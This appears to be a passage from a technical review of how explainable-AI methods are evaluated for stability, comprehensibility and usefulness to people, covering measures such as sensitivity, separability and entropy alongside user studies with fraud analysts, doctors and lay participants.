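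Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, instead compare explanations only between inputs that the model scores similarly. Inputs that are close together don't always get similar scores. When they added noise of at most 0.05 to each pixel of an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. For each image, they train a generator to produce variants with the same label and a similar score, and then average the change in the explanation.

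Kiourti and colleagues tested their new measure on pairs of networks, one trained well and one badly. An older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients as the least stable explainer for a network with 83.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but the fourth most stable for one with 56.9%. The new measure ranked the explainers in the same order for both networks, and they take this as evidence that it reflects the explainer and not the quality of the network. But the measure uses absolute distances, so an explainer that always returned small numbers would also rank well on both. They also defined similar scores loosely, allowing a difference of 5 units, which can multiply the odds of a label by about 150. SmoothGrad ranked second for stability in these tests and last for fidelity.

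### Running the explainer again

LIME and KernelSHAP work from random samples, so a new run gives slightly different numbers. Because the model and the input stay the same, all of this variation is error in the explainer.

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so four times as many samples halve it. Suppose LIME gives income an average weight of 40 and past defaults an average of 30, and each weight varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, about 8% of runs will rank defaults above income. With four times as many samples, the standard deviation falls to 2.5 and 0.2% of runs will rank defaults higher.

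The simplest measure is the average top-k overlap or rank correlation between repeated runs. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) uses the Pearson correlation, averaged over ten explanations of the same input. Each run needs a new random seed, since reusing one would give perfect agreement and hide the variation.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how far down a ranking users can trust the order. They run the explainer 50 times and draw a curve for each feature from the values it received. To calculate the separation between two features, they divide the area their curves share by the total area the curves cover, then subtract the result from 1. The separation is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. In the LIME example, quadrupling the samples raises the separation between income and defaults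 from 0.81 to 0.98. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold.

They compared LIME and SHAP on 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets, using the same number of samples for both. The underlying model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

| Dataset | SHAP's k at least as high as LIME's | LIME's k at least as high as SHAP's |
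|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% |
| Heart disease | 74% | 36% |
| Mobile | 96% | 16% |

Ties count in both columns. On the first two datasets, SHAP returned practically the same values every time, which Conti and colleagues attribute to the large sample. Having few features probably also helps. Eight features have only 256 combinations, so a large sample can cover them all, whereas LIME can alter continuous features in unlimited ways. SHAP's lead may therefore be smaller on images.

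A good explainer can have a low k. In synthetic tests, k fell as Conti and colleagues put more features into the same range of importance, because the true values were closer together. If the true contributions of two features are 20.1 and 20.0 points, their order will keep changing unless the sample is enormous, and a user should treat them as tied.

A separate question is how explanations vary with randomness in training the underlying model, which *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (2025) examines for language models. Retraining produces a different model, so a faithful explanation may have to change.

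### Changing the settings

Evaluators can measure sensitivity to settings by generating explanations with several reasonable values and comparing them as they would compare explanations from repeated runs. Some settings, such as the number of samples, affect only precision. Others, such as the baseline value, change what the explanation describes, so a different explanation isn't necessarily an error.

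Settings can also change a stability score directly. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz ratio of SmoothGrad, and of a variant of LIME, is at most G/(2σ), where G is the model's largest gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For the lender's model, G is 1, so the limit is 50 when σ is 0.01 and 5 when σ is 0.1. The actual ratios were 37 and 4. A developer can therefore get almost any stability score by adding noise, so evaluators should report fidelity at the same setting.

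### Testing the stability scores

In *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested maximum and average sensitivity on two cases where they considered the right score obvious. In one, they took explanations directly from a decision tree and expected a sensitivity of 0. In the other, they replaced both the explanations and the model's outputs with random noise and expected a sensitivity of 1.

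| Measure | Decision tree (expected 0) | Random noise (expected 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.000 | 0.010 |

They conclude that both measures are unreliable because random explanations score as almost perfectly stable. They attribute this to the restriction to nearby inputs, but that can't be the whole reason, since newly drawn noise differs just as much between close inputs as between distant ones. Sensitivity can also exceed 1. For an image of 10,000 pixels, two maps of independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 would be about 141 apart. A score of 0.01 suggests that the software rescaled the results or reused the same noise, so the fault may lie in the implementation rather than the formula. Either way, evaluators should score a random explainer with their own software before trusting a low sensitivity.

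A different weakness of the decision tree test is that it assumes a correct explanation never changes. A tree's explanation should change whenever an altered pixel sends the image down a different path. A measure that correctly detected this change would fail the test.

*Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) extended the two tests to other measures and reported that only the local Lipschitz ratio passed both. It then used the ratio to approve Grad-CAM heatmaps for a network that detects pneumonia in X-rays. The average was 0.082, below a threshold of about 0.1, but the standard deviation was 0.108, so some X-rays must have scored well above the threshold. The threshold also assumes a scale from 0 to 1, but the ratio has no upper limit either. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say no single value is ideal, so they use the ratio only to compare explainers.

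The choice of measure also affects comparisons between explainers of medical images. Lotto, Vascon and Roli (2026), in *Evaluating the robustness of explainable AI in medical image recognition*, tested ten explainers on three datasets and found that many were unstable even under imperceptible changes to the image. Under natural noise, some explainers kept highlighting the same area, while others better preserved the values of individual pixels. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) proposes using robustness to estimate how relevant an explanation is to doctors. This could work for comparing real explainers, but a heatmap that was the same for every patient would get a perfect robustness score.

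## Measuring comprehensibility

Comprehensibility is how well people can understand an explanation and reason with it. An explanation can be faithful and stable but too long or obscure for anyone to follow. Evaluators either estimate comprehensibility from the explanation's size, which a program can calculate, or give people tasks they can do only if they understand the explanation.

### Size and complexity

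The simplest size measures count the features in an attribution, the nodes in a tree or the rules in a list. For rules, evaluators also count the conditions in each rule and measure overlap, which is how often several rules apply to the same input.

Counting works poorly for attributions, because many explainers give every feature at least a little importance. Entropy measures how widely an attribution spreads its importance. The evaluator divides the absolute value of each attribution by the total to get shares p₁ to pₙ, then calculates H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The quantity 2^H is the effective number of features, which equals n when n features have equal shares. Here are two explanations that each divide 70 points among four features:

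| | Attributions | Features counted | Entropy | Effective number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | (64, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| Spread out | (20, 20, 15, 15) | 4 | 1.99 | 4.0 |

A reader who remembers only the top feature retains 91% of the total from the concentrated explanation but 29% from the spread-out one. However, entropy ignores position, so a hundred equally bright pixels have the same entropy whether they form one patch or are scattered across the image, even though the patch is much easier to read.

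Size measures do not capture whether the reader understands an explanation's terms. "V14 is −1.8" uses only one feature, but a loan applicant learns nothing from it. "Income is 1.2 standard deviations below the mean" and "income is 24,000" also use one feature each, but only the second is easy to check against a payslip.

The best size measure may also depend on the task. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage and colleagues had people help choose between models during training instead of fixing a size measure in advance. The choices tended to favour different size measures on different datasets.

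### Tasks that require understanding

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In verification, they judge whether the model would give a proposed output. In some counterfactual tasks, such as those in *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people change one feature so that the model's output changes. In other studies, researchers make the change and ask people what the model would do, which is easier to score. Tests of counterfactual simulatability in language models also use this second form, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* adds two measures: the number of practice cases people need to learn a model and how well they remember it afterwards.

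A badly designed test lets people predict the output without understanding the model. LIME displays the surrogate's predicted output, so a participant can read off the answer. Participants can also do well by solving the task themselves if the model is usually right. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tested people on texts that the models classified with 80% to 90% accuracy. Someone who ignored the explanations and classified every text correctly would have matched the model 80% to 90% of the time. The study first recorded people's answers without explanations, but a high starting score leaves little room for explanations to improve it.

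### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested several kinds of complexity separately. They wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that nobody had prior knowledge of the subject, and told participants that a machine-learning system had produced the rules. Participants did forward simulation, verification and counterfactual tasks. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of 367, having excluded the others mainly for failing the practice questions.

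The table shows how much longer people took to reach a correct answer. A defined concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use as a unit, such as "unwell" for "coughing or feverish".

| Added complexity | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more item in each rule's output | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant features | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

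Concepts had a significant effect in both domains, but repetition did not have one in either. The paper reports a significant effect of length only for food, although its p-values suggest the effect was in medicine instead. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept's conditions each time than when they named the concept and defined it separately. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, but a separate definition may slow readers down by making them look in two places.

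The experiments may overstate how much concepts make an explanation harder to follow. According to a longer report on them, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip rules that didn't apply. Each concept therefore added a reasoning step, while an extra rule often added only a line to scan. This is a good reason to count reasoning steps as well as lines.

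Complexity had no significant effect on accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. An evaluator who recorded only correct answers would have missed the differences in response time. The analysis also excluded more than half of the people recruited, so the response times come from people who are fairly comfortable with logic. Many loan applicants would probably find the same rules harder.

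### A transparent model that people could not predict

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people can predict a model's output better when they can see how it works. They showed 1,250 people details of New York apartments and, in four of five groups, a linear model's price predictions. Those four groups saw the same apartments and predictions, but differed in whether the model used two features or eight and whether its weights were visible. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones.

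The group that saw two weights made the smallest errors, and the group that saw eight made the largest, larger than those of the groups that saw none. Both results held in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. The researchers had predicted the result for two weights but noticed the one for eight only when they analysed the data.

The eight weights describe the model with perfect fidelity, yet people predicted its prices better without seeing them. To use the weights, people had to multiply and add eight terms for each apartment. Those who saw no weights estimated from the practice apartments instead, which was apparently easier. Seeing the weights also made people less likely to correct the model when it greatly overpriced an unusual apartment.

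### Which explanations helped people predict

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared explanation methods while controlling for the shortcuts described above. The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They saw 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. The explanations couldn't reveal the answers because they belonged to different inputs. The researchers also balanced the new inputs between ones the model got right and ones it got wrong, so knowing the true label didn't help students predict the output. In the counterfactual version, students saw an input with its output and predicted the output for an edited copy, first without and then with an explanation of the original.

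The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with significant changes in bold. The first two columns and the last two divide the same responses in different ways. The prototype method is a model that classifies an input by its similarity to known cases, and the decision boundary method shows a series of edits that would change the output. The composite combines the other four.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
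|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Even the two significant results are weak evidence. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The students also saw the examples a second time, which may have helped them regardless of what the explanations said. But the margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement of five points.

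The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's behaviour. These ratings did not appear to predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual test. The composite was among the highest rated but produced no clear improvement.

### How much fidelity people need

Baer, Zhang and colleagues varied fidelity in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) to see how it affects people's predictions. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a supposed AI had put into class A or class B, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. One group saw heatmaps that highlighted that stretch. The other three groups saw heatmaps shifted sideways, so that only part of the highlighted area covered the right place. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more.

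| Overlap with the right place | Average accuracy | Described the rule correctly | Said they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 | not stated |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Baer and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a fidelity threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference. But guessing would give 50% accuracy, so accuracy had almost no room to fall below 54%, and a steady decline to the level of guessing would have produced much the same results. The difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% fidelity was too uncertain to show whether small losses of fidelity matter.

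Even among the 51 participants who saw perfect heatmaps, only 23 got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Prediction and description therefore test partly different abilities, so an evaluator who needs people to explain a decision to someone else should test description too.

Asking people whether they understand is a poor substitute for either test. People's ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect (0.28 to 0.43), but in most cases hardly at all when the heatmaps were shifted and therefore misleading.

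### Fidelity against size

Shortening an explanation usually reduces its fidelity, because the shorter version leaves out part of what the model does. The shifted heatmaps both highlighted the wrong places and missed the right one, so they don't show how much the omission alone matters to people. Lage and colleagues describe a small qualitative study by Kulesza and colleagues that varied these two faults separately in explanations of a recommendation system. It found that completeness was important for forming an accurate picture of the system, so a shorter explanation isn't always easier to understand.

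A single fidelity score hides this trade, because a developer can raise the score by making the explanation longer. It is better to report fidelity at several sizes. Suppose a bank's network approves 80% of applicants, and an evaluator fits two kinds of surrogate to it, rule lists and trees. The table shows how often each agrees with the network:

| Number of conditions | Rule list | Tree |
|---|---|---|
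| 0 (approve everyone) | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 88% | 82% |
| 10 | 91% | 90% |
| 20 | 92% | 95% |
| 40 | 92% | 97% |

The curves for the rule list and the tree cross between 10 and 20 conditions. The rule list is better for a reader who can manage only five conditions, and the tree is better for an auditor who has an afternoon to study it. A paper that reported only each method's best score would show the tree ahead, 97% to 92%, but not that the tree needs 40 conditions to reach 97%.

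The same approach works for attributions. The evaluator keeps only the top feature, then the top two, and so on, and calculates fidelity each time. In the earlier example of an applicant who lost 40 points, credit use alone accounts for 55% of the deduction, and adding late payments brings this to 85%. If the dozen minor features contribute equally, each adds 1.25 percentage points, so a reader who wants the main reasons can reasonably stop at two features.

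The curve still assumes people can use the explanation correctly at every size. Suppose they apply the 10-condition tree correctly 98% of the time but the 40-condition tree only 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated to the tree's, they will predict the network's decision correctly 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 88% of the time with the small tree and 0.97 × 0.80 + 0.03 × 0.20 = 78% of the time with the large one, which is less accurate than assuming everyone gets approved. An evaluator who can run a user study should add a second curve showing how accurately people predict the model at each size.

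### Language models as judges

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask language models to judge explanations instead. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP and LIME, from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity, actionability and overall interpretability. They prompted it to answer as a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user.

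To check GPT-5.4's ratings, the researchers asked 48 people to rate explanations of a single prediction about whether a telephone customer would leave. They compared average ratings for four explanations on eight qualities, 32 pairs in all, and found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the people and the model.

This figure is less useful than it seems for choosing between explanations, because it mixes differences between explanations with differences between qualities. Suppose people and the language model both rate every explanation at about 6 for clarity and 3 for actionability, but rank the four explanations in opposite orders on each quality. The correlation over all eight pairs would still be 0.52.

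The correlations for single qualities avoid this problem, and they range from 1.00 for perceived simplicity to 0.63 for interpretability, 0.39 for clarity and −0.89 for actionability. As Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues point out, each comes from only four explanations, and two random rankings of four items match perfectly one time in 24. The study therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 can tell which of two explanations people will find clearer.

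Ratings also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-5.4's interpretability ratings of 9,988 explanation prompts had a correlation of 0.67 with those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.18 with those of Mistral Small 4, a smaller open model. The correlation between Claude's and Mistral's ratings was −0.02. GPT-5.4 also rated simplicity much lower when it answered as an end user than as a developer, but the comparison with people averaged over all four roles, so it did not test them individually.

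GPT-5.4 also rated faithfulness, but it saw only the explanation and a description of the case and could not query the underlying model. The prompt named the explainer, so SHAP's top score for faithfulness may partly reflect its reputation. For SHAP and LIME, the faithfulness ratings correlated at only −0.13 with a deletion measure.

People's ratings are a weak measure of understanding, so even a judge that reproduced them perfectly would be a weak measure too. A better test of a stand-in for people is whether it succeeds and fails at the same tasks they do. *CoAX* (2026) aims at this with a cognitive model, a program that imitates the strategies people use in forward simulation. Researchers could check any stand-in by repeating the apartment experiment with it. A language model that easily adds up eight terms would probably do well with the display that people found hardest.

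## Measuring usefulness to people

Usefulness is how much an explanation improves what people do with a model, so evaluators have to compare what people do with and without the explanation. People can understand an explanation, and even use it to predict the model's output, without making better decisions. For example, telling a fraud analyst that a model flagged an order because the billing and shipping addresses differ doesn't help if the analyst had already noticed the difference.

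### Choosing the task, the people and the outcome

Participants should be tested on a task that the explanation is meant to help with. If people use the model to make decisions, such as approving loans, the evaluator measures how often their decisions turn out to be right. If they look for the model's errors, the evaluator mixes right and wrong outputs and records how many of each they accept. If they want to contest an outcome, the evaluator could introduce a clerical error into a figure in some refused loan applications, give each participant the refusal with its explanation, and count how many challenge the wrong figure. Challenges to correct figures should count against the explanation, because people who dispute every figure will find every error.

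The participants should be the people who will use the explanations. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) reports that researchers commonly recruit stand-ins from online panels, and that only 7% of the studies it reviewed focused on a particular application area. Stand-ins are reasonable if the users are members of the public, but they are a poor substitute for professionals, who may already know most of what an explanation contains.

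The evaluator also needs about 2,600 independent decisions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 83% at the usual 5% significance level. Few studies with experts come close to that number, so a finding of "no significant difference" often doesn't rule out a small benefit.

### What each comparison isolates

A test of usefulness needs at least four conditions. Suppose a bank asks loan officers to judge which past applicants repaid their loans:

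| What the officers see | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Application only | 70% |
| Application and the model's prediction | 78% |
| Application, prediction and explanation | 81% |
| Application, prediction and a random or empty explanation | 80% |

Seeing the model's prediction raises the officers' accuracy from 70% to 78%, and adding the explanation raises it to 81%. But an explanation with no information about the model also adds 2 points, perhaps because having something to read makes officers take more care, so only the remaining point can come from the content of the real explanation. The bank should also check how often the model is right by itself. If it is right 83% of the time, even officers who see the explanation are less accurate than the model alone.

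Random and empty explanations are different controls. An empty explanation, such as "the details of this application led to a low score", is true but adds no information, whereas a random one can mislead people because it lists features that the model may not have used. If people do better with an explanation than with a random one, but no better than with the prediction alone, the result shows only that the explanation does less harm than the random one.

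*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which five anaesthetists judged the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. The anaesthetists did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge. The researchers never tested them with the prediction alone, so the whole improvement could have come from the prediction.

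### Two studies with the same fraud analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts who review orders for a large online retailer. The retailer's model, a type of random forest, gives each order a risk score, and the analysts decide the doubtful cases. They first reviewed 200 orders using only the order data, then 200 with the score as well, and finally 300 orders with explanations from each of three methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which is designed for models made of decision trees.

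Half of the orders were fraudulent, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The analysts got 62.0% right with the data alone, 51.0% with the score, and between 56.5% (TreeInterpreter) and 59.7% (SHAP) with explanations. The explanations seemed to restore most of the accuracy lost when analysts saw the score, but none of the three was significantly better than the score alone. Jesus and colleagues had chosen the sample size to detect differences of 15 points, and the largest gain was only 8.7 points.

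Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and made it more like their normal work. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass suspicious orders to a senior colleague, and used 500 orders per condition. They added two controls, one that showed randomly chosen features and one that showed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

They also changed the main outcome from accuracy to the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. They estimated that approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value, and that rejecting a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value on average, because some customers pay another way and most come back.

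| Condition | Revenue lost | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

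The score made the analysts faster, mainly because they passed fewer orders to a senior colleague. The times include a ten-minute penalty for each order passed on, and the share of such orders fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The explanations brought no significant improvement over the score alone on any measure, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. Random and irrelevant features gave similar results to the real explanations.

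The table also shows why accuracy is a bad outcome measure here. Someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. If fraudulent and legitimate orders have the same average value, that person would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition.

The experiment is good evidence against a large benefit, but it can't rule out a small one. Each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent orders, so the share of fraud caught is uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction. The order of the conditions may also have affected the times. SHAP was the first explainer the analysts saw, and the controls came last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that by then the analysts had learned to ignore explanations.

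The score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by almost 6 in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate in the first study may be partly responsible. The different mix of orders can't explain the reversal by itself. If the analysts had kept their error rates from the second study on an equal mix of fraudulent and legitimate orders, they would have got 65% right with the data alone and 69% with the score. They must have judged orders differently in the first study, perhaps because they expected less fraud than it contained. Chance may also have contributed, since the first two stages of that study had only 200 orders each.

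In interviews, the analysts asked for context that a list of features doesn't provide, such as how the highlighted features related to their past decisions. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so they could find the relevant data without scanning the whole order.

### Why satisfaction, trust and confidence are poor outcomes

The analysts in the second study became more confident without performing better. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, the condition that lost the most revenue.

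Empty explanations are a good way to test ratings, because a useful rating should put them below informative ones. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used them in a study that taught people two chess tactics. Participants practised on up to ten puzzles, with a program recommending the best move when they made a mistake, and then solved up to five without help. One group saw only the recommendations. Another also saw empty explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw informative ones that named the tactic. The score rewards solving a puzzle quickly and in few attempts:

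| Group | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty explanation | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

An evaluator using only the practice scores would have ranked the empty explanations first. On the test, people who had seen informative explanations did significantly better than those who had seen empty ones, but not significantly better than those who had seen none. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

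Shymanski and colleagues say their study demonstrates that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness. Their results don't support this, because people given either kind of explanation were no more satisfied than those given none, and the researchers tested no incorrect explanations. The groups were also small, with 29 to 35 survey respondents each, and the researchers excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts as incomplete or careless.

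A larger study by the same team, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), gives clearer results. The researchers asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Empty explanations restated that the recommended age would pay the most, while informative ones gave a reason, for example that a person with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments. On the test that followed, people were wrong by an average of 2.52 years after informative explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none.

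The difference between informative and empty explanations was significant, but people were about equally satisfied with the program whichever kind it gave. Again, empty explanations did not make people significantly more satisfied with the practice than no explanation did. People who did better on the test rated the practice more highly (a correlation of −0.39 between satisfaction and error), but they filled in the survey after the test, so they may have been rating their own performance. In both studies, researchers wrote the explanations to teach a task, so the results are evidence about ratings but are little evidence of how well explainers such as LIME teach people.

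Asking people which explanation they prefer has a similar weakness. Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of how a network recognised animals. Their choices correlated with the body parts they considered important, such as an elephant's trunk, so the survey largely measured plausibility.

Ratings can show that an explanation is obviously bad or slow to use, but they are a poor guide to whether a reasonable-looking one improves decisions. The fraud analysts rated the quality of the information much lower when the explanations were random or irrelevant. In the first fraud study, they gave LIME the lowest marks for helping them decide quickly, and they did decide more slowly with LIME than with the other two explainers.

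### When a simpler task gives the wrong answer

Researchers often test understanding by asking people to predict a model's output, and they often treat good results as a sign that an explanation will be useful. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared this task with a real decision. They showed people photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its judgements by either showing four similar meals or listing the ingredients it had recognised.

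In one experiment, 183 people predicted what an AI would decide. In another, 102 people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendations and its explanations.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding: share who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
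| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People were 15 points better at overruling a mistaken AI when they saw similar meals, but the results of the prediction task did not suggest this. People's preferences also reversed between the tasks, and those making real decisions preferred the explanation that left them worse at overruling the AI when it was wrong.

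Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. Predicting the AI forces people to study the explanation, but someone making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. A third experiment supports this. In it, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which made them pay more attention. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. The study compared only two explanations on one topic, so it shows that prediction tasks can mislead but not how often they do.

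The experiment also shows why evaluators need to know how well the model does by itself. People got 46% of the decisions right without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with explanations as well. The explanations significantly improved people's decisions, yet someone who accepted every recommendation would have got 75% right.

### Explanations that make people accept wrong outputs

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. An explanation can increase over-reliance while raising average accuracy, so evaluators should report results separately for right and wrong outputs. Suppose an explanation changes how often doctors accept a model's diagnoses:

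| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Doctors' accuracy if the model is right 90% of the time | 87% | 89.5% |
| Doctors' accuracy if the model is right 70% of the time | 81% | 78.5% |

The explanation makes doctors more willing to accept the model's outputs, whether right or wrong. This helps on average if the model is good and hurts if it is mediocre, but in both cases the doctors catch only 40% of the model's errors instead of 60%. An experimenter who includes few wrong outputs could mistake this change for better judgement.

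Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, measured both kinds of acceptance. They showed 139 people photographs with the true labels, but not the model's answers, and asked whether the model had been right. For each photograph, people saw either one heatmap or the model's confidence in its top three answers. The model was right half the time. Some figures in the table are derived from the published accuracies.

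| What people saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 75% | 36% | 69.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 78% | 58% | 60.3% |
| LRP | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| SHAP | 34% | 22% | 55.8% |
| LIME | 59% | 50% | 54.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% | 53.2% |

People tended to trust outputs explained with Grad-CAM and doubt those explained with SHAP, but neither method helped them much to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Simple confidence scores worked better than any heatmap. SHAP would have looked very poor in a study that tested only right outputs, and like the best method in one that tested only wrong outputs.

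People can trust a model much more when its explanations are misleading than when they are truthful. Labarta and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with 41 participants and a model that used race and gender to decide on bail. Some participants saw an explanation that named acceptable factors instead, such as earlier prison sentences. According to Buçinca and colleagues, people trusted the model almost 10 times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed its bias. The model and its decisions were the same in both cases.

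Doctors can be misled too. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, cites an experiment in which radiologists did worse when computer-generated marks on images were deliberately put in the wrong places. It also cites a 2023 randomised study of diagnoses as evidence that biased explanations can reduce accuracy.

Researchers can observe over-reliance by recording people's decisions before and after they see an explanation. Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, did this with 179 people who decided on loan applications from a Dutch bank's records. Participants saw a model's prediction, made a decision, read an explanation and decided again. The explanation was a list of important features, a rule, or a change that would have reversed the prediction. The researchers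 told some participants that the model was 96% accurate and others that it was 63% accurate, although everyone saw two right and two wrong predictions. Both the style of explanation and the stated accuracy significantly affected people's decisions.

The before-and-after design has two limits. People may change their minds simply because they get a second chance, so the experiment needs a group that decides twice without seeing an explanation. Committing to an initial decision can also make people think harder. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to decide for themselves before seeing a recommendation. Asking people to decide first is therefore a promising remedy for over-reliance, but a test that does this may underestimate over-reliance in normal use.

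### Whether fidelity scores predict usefulness

People often cite *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) as evidence that the explainer with the best fidelity score is not also the most useful. If so, fidelity scores can't replace user studies, which are expensive. The researchers asked 320 members of the public whether an image network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and most also saw one visual aid. One of the aids, Extremal Perturbation, searches for the small part of the image that best supports the label. A third of the labels were right, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes that the researchers had caused by subtly altering the image.

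| Visual aid | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

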